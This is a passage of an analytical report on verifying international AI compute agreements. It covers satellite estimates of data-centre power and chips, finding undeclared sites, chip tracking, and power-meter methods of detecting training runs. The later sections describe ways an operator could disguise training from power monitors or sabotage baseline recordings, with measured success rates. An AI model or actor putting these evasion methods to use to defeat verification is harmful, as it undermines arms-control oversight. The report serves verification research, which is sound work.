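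The researchers therefore compare their results with other evidence. Air-quality permits list the number and capacity of backup generators, and their total capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though this is less true of the largest new sites. Companies also announce power figures or chip numbers. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a building holds, it calculates the power from that number and trusts the result more than an estimate based on cooling.

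### Stargate Abilene step by step

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings full of chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The table tracks the site's construction, as reported in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Evidence | Buildings running | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Builders begin clearing land | 0 | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, and a company announces that the first phase is live | 1 | 103 MW |
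| 24 December 2025 | A state filing gives this as the completion date for Building 2 | 2 | 206 MW |
| 24 March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but have fewer cars outside | 2 | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Estimate: a month after Oracle said that 200 MW was running | 4 | 412 MW |
| 28 July 2026 | Buildings 5 to 8 have roofs, but work continues inside | 4 | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle says it has delivered six buildings | 6 | 618 MW |
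| 1 November 2026 | Estimate based on how long earlier buildings took | 8 | 824 MW |

Images were most useful for dating construction and less reliable for determining when a building started running. In late July, all eight buildings were structurally complete, but Epoch AI counted only four as operational. Counting all eight would have given an estimate of 824 MW, twice the estimate for four.

Epoch AI estimated the total power of each building from six sources, including the cooling equipment, the chips and company reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. The database gives an IT power of 103 MW per building, or 824 MW for all eight. Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings also works out to 103 MW each, but the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported that number. The match is between two companies' figures, so it does not show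 how accurate an estimate from images alone would have been.

The next step is from power to chips. Epoch AI lists 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips in Buildings 3 and 4. It chose the B300 partly because the chillers there are slightly larger than at the first two buildings, which suggests the same number of servers using a little more power each. In 8-bit calculations, each chip counts as about 2.53 H100s:

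100,800 × 2.53 ≈ 255,000 H100-equivalents

Four such pairs of buildings give the site's total of 1,019,000. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* listed the first four buildings at 421 MW instead of 412 MW, but gave the same compute figure.

Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power based only on cooling equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The table applies that error to cost and compute, starting from the current figures for Abilene. The last row is for an analyst who also does not know whether the owner installed H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each, or the newer chips.

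| Quantity | Epoch AI's figure | Range from cooling equipment | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | 590–1,150 MW | 2 |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $22–44 billion | 2 |
| H100-equivalents, newer chips | 1,019,000 | 730,000–1,430,000 | 2 |
| H100-equivalents, chip type unknown | | 420,000–1,430,000 | 3.4 |

Having eight buildings does not make the estimate more precise. They use similar chillers, so if the model overestimates one chiller, it overestimates them all.

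The cost range in the table reflects only the error in the power estimate, with every gigawatt of IT power priced at $38 billion. When Epoch AI launched the database a year earlier, it used $44 billion per gigawatt, which would put Abilene at $36 billion. The true cost also depends on which chips Oracle bought and the price it negotiated.

### Equal power, unequal compute

The range of compute estimates widens most when analysts have to guess which chips a data centre uses. Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Omaha site assign the same power to every building but more compute to the later ones.

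| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Building 3 has almost three times as much compute as Building 1, and Building 5 may have ten times as much. These figures are partly guesses, because when a company does not disclose its chips, Epoch AI usually assumes that it installed the types it was buying in the previous quarter. Google could have replaced the chips in Building 1 since 2024, and an optical image would probably look much the same.

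Power can also be a misleading guide to compute when comparing countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated IT power of 170 MW, or 18% of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it has only 7% of Colossus 2's compute, because it uses Huawei's less efficient chips. A treaty that capped each country's data centres in megawatts would therefore allow Chinese developers much less computing than American ones, at least until their chips improved.

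The Horinger estimate also depends on how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity of each building by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. If Huawei filled every rack, compute would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents without any visible change to the buildings.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar criticism in late 2024. According to FAS, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts can hardly tell how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. Epoch AI has since shown that power is easier to estimate than they suggested. Information about the number and type of chips still comes mostly from sales data and company statements.

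### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that it can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". The evidence comes from Epoch AI's own comparisons. In two cases, it obtained the true cooling capacity of a building, and its estimates were almost perfect. In others, it compared its cooling model's results with less certain reference values, such as power estimates based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those values.

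The second comparison may overstate the model's accuracy, because the largest error was higher until the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data. A fairer test would use sites that were not used to build the model. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could also be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

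The FAS study also compares figures for the original Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity was 300 MW. That range is too wide for the comparison to show much about accuracy. The 300 MW is also only what the local utility agreed to supply, and the site has its own gas turbines. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this was not an outside check.

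Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these estimates against metered power or counted chips. Such a test could give analysts only the images of several sites, then compare their estimates with the owners' true figures. Electricity bills alone would not establish a site's capacity, because Epoch AI says that data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. A site that averages 300 MW could therefore have a capacity of 375 to 500 MW.

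### Checking companies' announcements

The FAS study compared what companies said about two sites with what was visible from above, and found differences at both. It did not try to measure compute.

The first site was in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each. FAS examined eight images taken between 3 May 2024 and 13 November 2025, two of them free Sentinel-2 images and the rest from Google Earth. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed the site's outline and disturbed earth inside it, so the announcement was true.

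On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But on 3 April the builders had not finished the foundations, and images from 28 May and 10 June showed them still working on the ground layers. The steel frame was only nearing completion around 22 August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The opening date also slipped. In October 2024, Khazna said the data centre would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In November 2025, builders were still working on the roof. By then, Khazna had already changed its schedule, with the first phase due in December 2026. Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build, so the first date was unlikely, but satellite images let outsiders check it without asking the company.

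FAS identified three substations at Colossus in an image from 19 October 2025. The local utility had said that one would supply 150 MW. Another was about the same size, so FAS inferred that it could also supply 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's plans. Without the utility's figure for the first substation, FAS could have inferred little about the second one's capacity from its size.

The most important discrepancy at Colossus was in the number of gas turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and FAS counted 12 in the October image. The photographs that revealed the breach came from an aeroplane, but FAS thinks a satellite image could have revealed it too, because the turbines are large and stand in neat rows outdoors.

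A turbine limit is much easier to check than a limit on compute, because satellite images show the turbines that the permit restricts. FAS recommends optical images mainly for following construction, when large parts of a site change from month to month. Before the roof goes on, images of half-built foundations may even show how many rows of racks the owner plans. Once the site is running, often little changes outside except the cars.

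### Heat as evidence that a site is running

At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete about two months before Epoch AI thinks they started running. Thermal images might show more precisely when a building starts running, because chillers and transformers warm up when the computers start drawing power. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal satellites can often detect that a data centre has started running days or weeks before the public hears about it. SatVu is a British company that sells such images to investors and others.

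In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that mines bitcoin. Some of the cooling units and transformers are warm and others are not. The image was already about two years old, although Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) describes it as showing "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the satellite HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed, and HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*.

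SatVu had no working satellite when it made its claims. An analyst would need two images to date the start of operation, one from before the equipment warmed up and one from after.

The company launched another satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record lists it as operational. Its orbit crosses the equator at about noon and midnight local time. The midnight passes should be more useful for observing data centres, because roofs have lost much of the heat they absorbed from the sun. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the satellite's first pictures, of two refineries and a gas plant. HotSat-2 photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. This suggests that thermal images can reveal industrial activity before it is announced, but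 a refinery is much hotter than a data centre.

Other thermal evidence comes from drones. SynMax, which also sells monitoring services, used them to confirm that parts of Abilene were running, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images too. Drones can take much sharper pictures because they fly close to the site. However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a state can refuse drones access to its airspace, whereas a satellite needs no permission. FAS expects HotSat-2's images to show useful detail at data centres but leaves the testing to later research. Almost all the public evidence that thermal satellites can detect when a data centre starts running therefore comes from the company that sells the images.

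SatVu also exaggerates how much its customers need thermal images. ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* reports the company's claim that only thermal images can establish whether a site is operating, but Epoch AI found signs of operation at Horinger in ordinary optical images. Moving fan blades left coloured smears on the cooling towers because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026, condensed water vapour was also visible above some of the towers. These signs show that the cooling is on but not how hard the computers are working.

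Thermal images would not easily measure that either, because they record the temperature of surfaces, and cooling towers carry away much of the data centre's heat in water vapour. Repeated images might distinguish a data centre that runs constantly from one that is mostly idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for sites that stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

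### Which limits officials could check from orbit

A construction moratorium would be the easiest limit to check at a known site. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and even free satellite images would have shown the work within weeks. The images would not show whether the chips inside had been upgraded in breach of a ban.

A limit in megawatts is easier to check if officials look for changes instead of trying to measure the total. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company, declares 420 MW of IT power at its site. If that is correct, an estimate based only on cooling equipment would usually fall between 300 and 590 MW, so officials could not use it to prove that Alder had secretly gone up to 450 MW. But if Alder went from 100 chillers to 150 of the same model, its cooling capacity would rise by half, however much heat each one removes, and officials would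 have good reason to ask for an inspection. They could miss a rise in IT power if Alder had started with spare cooling, as Google appears to have in Omaha, so they would need to record each site's spare cooling capacity when the agreement began.

The same error matters for legal thresholds. Officials enforcing a 25 MW limit, like the limits in several Ohio communities, could be confident that a 100 MW site broke it, but they would need permits or electricity records to decide whether a 30 MW site did.

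A cap in H100-equivalents is even harder to check by satellite. If Alder's cap is 200,000, a site with 240 MW of IT power would comply if it were filled with H100s, because it would hold about 171,000 of them. If it were filled with the same chips as Abilene, it would have about 297,000 H100-equivalents and exceed the cap by almost half. Even if officials knew the site's power exactly, they could not tell whether Alder had broken the rule. They would have to send inspectors inside or track the chips from the factory.

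## Whether satellites can find an undeclared data centre

A government that wanted to exceed a limit on compute would probably avoid sites that its rivals already watch, and could build another data centre without reporting it. Analysts would then have to pick it out of thousands of buildings that also have large fans, substations and heavy power use, without a company statement about its location.

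Data centres can be hard to locate even when nobody is hiding them. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a list of addresses to look for each site in satellite and aerial images, but could not find and measure them all. Possible reasons include out-of-date images, addresses that belong to another building on the same campus, and sites too new to appear on any map.

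Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, rumours or existing databases before it looks at images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that its database omits more than half of the world's AI compute. Most of that compute is probably not secret, but a treaty inspector could not assume this.

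### What researchers disagree about

Wasil, Reed and colleagues take the most optimistic view in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They consider infrared images particularly promising because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask, and they think this heat could reveal a large data centre even if ordinary images did not. They also expect machine learning to help analysts sort through the images. But they accept that any single method can fail, and describe nine others.

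MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful. It says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not reliably distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment could help. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but an analyst who found an unknown data centre would still not know whether the treaty covered it.

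Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. They describe six ways to verify an agreement, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, and none of the six depends on images. They expect well-hidden sites, and training spread over many small clusters, to be hard to find. But they also note that hiding a data centre costs more and involves more people, any of whom might reveal it. Teague and colleagues studied one option, data centres on the seabed, and concluded that a government is comparatively unlikely to choose it, though some risk remains.

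These views conflict less than they seem to, because Wasil and colleagues mainly discuss whether a sensor can detect heat, while the others ask whether an analyst would recognise its source. A 100 MW bitcoin mine gives off as much heat as a 100 MW AI data centre. The Texas site in SatVu's thermal image is the largest cryptocurrency mine in the United States, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, and some use as much as 500 MW. A search for heat alone would find many of these mines before finding a secret AI project.

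### How small a site an automated search can find

One published test gives a rough idea of the smallest data centre that software can recognise from above. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which ranged from a 0.5 MW university cluster to a 3.2 MW facility.

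Detection gets harder at around this size because of differences in cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site a tenth of that size uses the same sort of equipment as a hospital or hotel.

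The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of how many data centres exist. Pilz and Heim's figures are probably too low because they left out many corporate and Chinese sites.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centres at least this large | Detection by satellite if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Mostly works |
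| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between the figures above and below | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Does not work |

If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be hard to hide. They also acknowledge that the 10 MW limit is based only on Clymer's test. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they have not published what they can do.

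The same amount of computing will also become harder to find as chips improve. With the chips at Abilene, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 80 MW. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the chips of 2031 would need less than 8 MW for the same capacity. A cluster that analysts could probably find today would then fall below the limit in Clymer's test.

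Clymer's result also omits an error rate that a treaty inspector needs. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centres the program missed, but not how often it mistook another building for one. Researchers have measured both kinds of error for other targets. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a program that found 94% of the fracking wells in sharp satellite images, and 90% of the objects it marked were wells. With coarser Sentinel-2 images, it found 88% of the wells.

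These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers used images of places they already knew had wells. In a national search, almost no buildings would be secret data centres, so even a program that was rarely wrong about each building would produce mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Consider an invented example. A country has 20,000 buildings large enough to hold a cluster that the treaty forbids, and five of them do. A program detects 90% of undeclared data centres and raises a false alarm for 1% of other buildings:

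true finds = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alarms = 19,995 × 0.01 ≈ 200

The program classifies 99% of the buildings correctly, but only about one in 45 of the buildings it flags is a data centre. To match the fracking test, where 90% of detections were correct, it could wrongly flag no more than one ordinary building in 40,000.

Analysts could therefore check the results against other evidence, such as electricity records. Suppose these records look suspicious for 80% of undeclared sites and 5% of other buildings. The table compares a search that requires both signals with one that accepts either.

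| Buildings the analysts investigate | True finds, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious images | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| Suspicious images and electricity records | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| Suspicious images or electricity records | 4.9 | 1,190 | 0.4% |

If analysts require both signals, they have about 14 buildings to investigate instead of more than 200. But the chance of finding all five real sites is then only about 19%. How much this matters depends on the treaty. The risk that rivals will find even one site might deter a government that expects to run several secret ones. If a single hidden cluster could do great harm, finding three or four out of five is not enough.

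The calculation also assumes that the two checks produce false alarms for different reasons. But a bitcoin mine looks suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. If 50 of the 200 false alarms were bitcoin mines and the electricity records ruled out none of them, nearly 60 false alarms would remain instead of ten. Records of chip purchases would be a better second check in this case, because bitcoin miners use different kinds of chips from AI developers.

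Images are far more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose an informant says that one of 50 buildings in a city is a secret data centre. The same program would have a 90% chance of detecting it and would raise only half a false alarm on average. About two alarms in three would be real, compared with one in 45 in the national search.

For the remaining suspects, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory. They would reserve harsher steps, such as demanding a temporary shutdown of some clusters or imposing partial penalties, for cases that remain unresolved. This order makes sense when ten of 14 suspects are innocent, but it also gives a guilty government time to prepare.

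### What nuclear monitoring found and missed

States have used satellites to look for secret weapons programmes for decades, and the record suggests that satellites are better at watching known sites than at finding new ones. Wasil and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, so it already has a declaration or a location to start from. In another of their examples, the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to reveal new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Analysts had known the site's location since the 1960s.

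North Korea provides examples of both kinds of error. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri was an underground nuclear site. American inspectors visited the following year and found empty tunnels. In 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a uranium enrichment plant inside a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Satellites had photographed the complex for many years, but outside analysts had not identified the plant from those images.

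According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), no automatic method can tell whether a facility is making nuclear weapons, because the visible signs are too subtle and vary too much from site to site. Governments also disguise these signs. The institute hopes that combining optical and thermal images of the same sites will eventually provide enough data to train an automatic system, and it has tested the combination with professional analysts and students.

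A large AI data centre should be easier to recognise than a weapons workshop, because cooling equipment and substations look much the same everywhere. But many more ordinary facilities resemble it. Hundreds of ordinary data centres around the world use more than 10 MW, while a country may have only a handful of uranium enrichment plants.

### Electricity, trade, money and people

Other kinds of evidence can reveal a secret data centre directly or help analysts decide where to point a satellite. Electricity use is the most obvious, since a large cluster cannot run without power. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for a high load that hardly changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power when they are closed. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories have the same flat pattern, so the pattern alone cannot identify a data centre.

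Electricity companies can provide electricity records to their own government, but a rival government would need the companies' cooperation to get them. Wasil and colleagues suggest espionage or devices that measure grid activity as alternatives. They think analysts could convert a site's total energy use into a rough number of operations, but this might reveal only large violations. MIRI's researchers calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to be a useful sign. They would also look for power plants that are not connected to the grid.

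Customs records show when a country imports more chips than its declared data centres can use. The US State Department already does something similar for American defence equipment through its Blue Lantern programme, checking buyers before it approves a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. Customs records are less helpful for countries that make their own AI chips, such as China, because those chips never cross a border.

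A secret project would also have to pay for its hardware. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. Wasil and colleagues propose requiring banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, a single bank report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. A government that controls its own banks could suppress such reports, so financial evidence is probably more useful against companies and smaller states than against a major power. Baker and colleagues add that auditors could compare an organisation's accounts with its activities. The organisation could forge documents, but more people would then have to keep the secret.

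Those people may be the best source of all. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

The 1% is invented, and a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely could make it much lower. The chance also depends heavily on the number of people, and would fall to 26% with only 30. Baker and colleagues expect AI to automate much of AI development, which would leave fewer potential informants, although people might still have to build and repair the data centres.

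Treaty members could encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. An engineer in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk than a banker in New York, and might have no way to contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews, so that inspectors meet employees in person even if no one has asked to talk.

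### How counting chips limits what can be hidden

None of these methods can prove that no secret data centre exists. Chip records can at least show how large one could be, because nobody can hide more chips than factories have made:

undeclared chips ≤ chips made − chips counted at declared sites − chips scrapped

Tracking chips works because the supply chain has several bottlenecks besides TSMC. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI's researchers count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch. They also favour tracking chips over data centres because some data centres run governments' classified networks.

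Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be missing today. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million, which would leave around a million, or 5% of the total, as the most a single hidden cluster could contain.

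The world's stock of AI compute is now probably larger. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the 15.1 gigawatts of data centres in Epoch AI's database hold about 15 million. If this is 46% of the world's total, that total is about 33 million. The uncertainty in the 46% alone gives a range of 19 to 50 million.

The table calculates how much computing capacity would be untracked if different shares of a stock of 33 million H100-equivalents were missing from the records. It compares each result with Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and shows how long the untracked chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP if they all worked together at 40% of their peak speed.

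| Untracked share | Basis | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company | 7.4 million | 6.6 times | 9 hours |
| 5% | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough bound | 1.65 million | 1.5 times | 2 days |
| 1.5% | AI Futures Project's estimate for its treaty | 495,000 | 0.4 times | 6 days |
| 0.024% | Share that would make the run take a year | 8,000 | 0.007 times | 1 year |

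These are upper limits, and any secret cluster is probably much smaller. Most untraced chips are probably in ordinary offices, universities and commercial data centres whose owners have no reason to hide them. A government would have to gather the chips in one place, or link many sites for decentralised training, before it could use them all in one training run.

Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips disappear from sales records. Epoch AI counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of diverted or missing chips up to the end of 2025. That is a quarter of the compute that China is estimated to have imported legally or produced itself. Courts have not confirmed most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher, because journalists and officials miss many cases. The alleged total is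 one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute at Google's Omaha site.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors under a treaty followed every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, they would need to search only for chips made before the treaty began. Those hidden chips would age and break while declared data centres replaced theirs with better ones.

Whether a small untracked share is acceptable depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would compete against legal projects with 65 times as much compute, so the group thinks the secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous capability, so larger legal projects would not help. The same 495,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP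 in about an hour and a half.

Inspectors would have to account for 99.976% of the world's stock of AI chips to ensure that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on hidden chips would take at least a year. The remaining 8,000 H100s would draw about 11 MW, close to the smallest size that Clymer's program could recognise, and newer chips would need less power for the same computation. At that scale, a treaty would depend mainly on chip records and informants to identify suspected sites, which inspectors could then check by satellite.

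## Telling what a data centre is used for

Many proposed rules limit what people do with chips, which satellites cannot observe. Suppose a treaty lets a company serve customers but bans large training runs. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI points out, so a site that switched from inference to training would keep the same buildings, chillers and substation. A rented site also looks the same whoever rents it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another country to evade checks that rely on a chip's location or shipping records. A rule on how a company allocates its chips' time is even harder to check from above, because only the company's records show the allocation.

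Satellites could help confirm that a data centre is shut down. Chips without power cannot train a model, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking a shutdown through the site's electricity supply, its backup generators and perhaps thermal images. If the site is running, a rival needs its owner's cooperation to find out what it is being used for. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations on their own.

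### What governments could add on the ground

MIRI's researchers rated how feasible various checks are and estimated how long governments would need to design and install them. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The table lists the main checks, roughly in order of how much access they need to the operator's machines.

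| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Both sides monitor fences, entrances and cameras | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors compare power use with recordings of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Engineers limit the links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Secure devices beside the chips monitor their activity | Medium | 2–5 years |
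| Chips prove their location by answering signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |

These estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and MIRI's researchers say they have low confidence in most of them.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers. One is security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip does. Two use equipment outside the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three layers each missed a breach 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time.

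The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, if every government trusted the chips' suppliers. Engineers could add sensors and some taps to existing data centres, as the AI Futures Project proposes with its retrofit kits. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

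Most treaty designers prefer simpler methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors and five would use tamper-proof cameras, but only three would re-run declared work.

### Counting and watching the chips

An inspector could find out what satellites can't show, such as whether a 240 MW site holds 171,000 H100-equivalents or 297,000. That is most of what officials need to know about a declared site to enforce a capacity cap. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips against the owner's register instead of examining every one. The chips would need identifiers that are hard to copy, because ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake.

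A count is valid only for the day of the visit. Cameras could show whether anyone later brought in more chips, took some away or changed the cables between them. Data centres already have security cameras, but a rival government would want to install its own or at least share control of the existing ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent by letting the United States and the Soviet Union each keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. Neither counts nor cameras would show what the chips were calculating.

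### Measuring power

During training, the chips calculate together, exchange their corrections to the model and start again, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether readings from a meter on a data centre's main supply could reveal the cycle. The cycle's speed drifts when chips overheat or network links get congested, so they used a sonar method for tracking a tone whose pitch drifts. Given five minutes of data with at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, and wrongly flagged 1% of inference as training.

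They also tried eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated their method. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but they could still detect at least 87% of such runs from a whole day of meter readings. In small experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

All the power readings came from a computer model, and the researchers had to assume how strongly inference makes power fluctuate. Readings from a real data centre might be noisier. Other equipment with a cycle of about a second would also set off the alarm.

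A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took readings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly when it updates the model's weights.

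Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. The hardest disguise to detect was adjusting only a small part of the model and scattering the adjustments among ordinary inference. Their software caught between 48% and 88% of these cases, and at least 98% once they added a rule for detecting the dip. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

These overheads are higher than MIRI's researchers feared in 2024, when they thought an operator might disguise training while slowing it by only 20%. But they want verification to make a breach at least 100 times slower, since a determined state could spend billions of dollars on cheating. Every disguise in the simulations needed less than four times the usual compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, developers would make up for a fourfold increase in about nine months.

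Software trained on examples of cheating may also miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. MIRI's researchers therefore suggested recording the power use of permitted work while an inspector reads the code, and later treating anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 chip. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, officials would get about 11,000 an hour and would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

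An operator could sabotage this method by secretly training a model while the inspector made the recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work, and the monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector, and it still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

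Power readings also do not show what a computation is for. Safety research and capabilities research both involve training, and an AI system that does research for its developer runs on inference, as a customer's chatbot does. The readings could therefore help to enforce a ban on training but would be of little use for enforcing a rule on how compute is allocated.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

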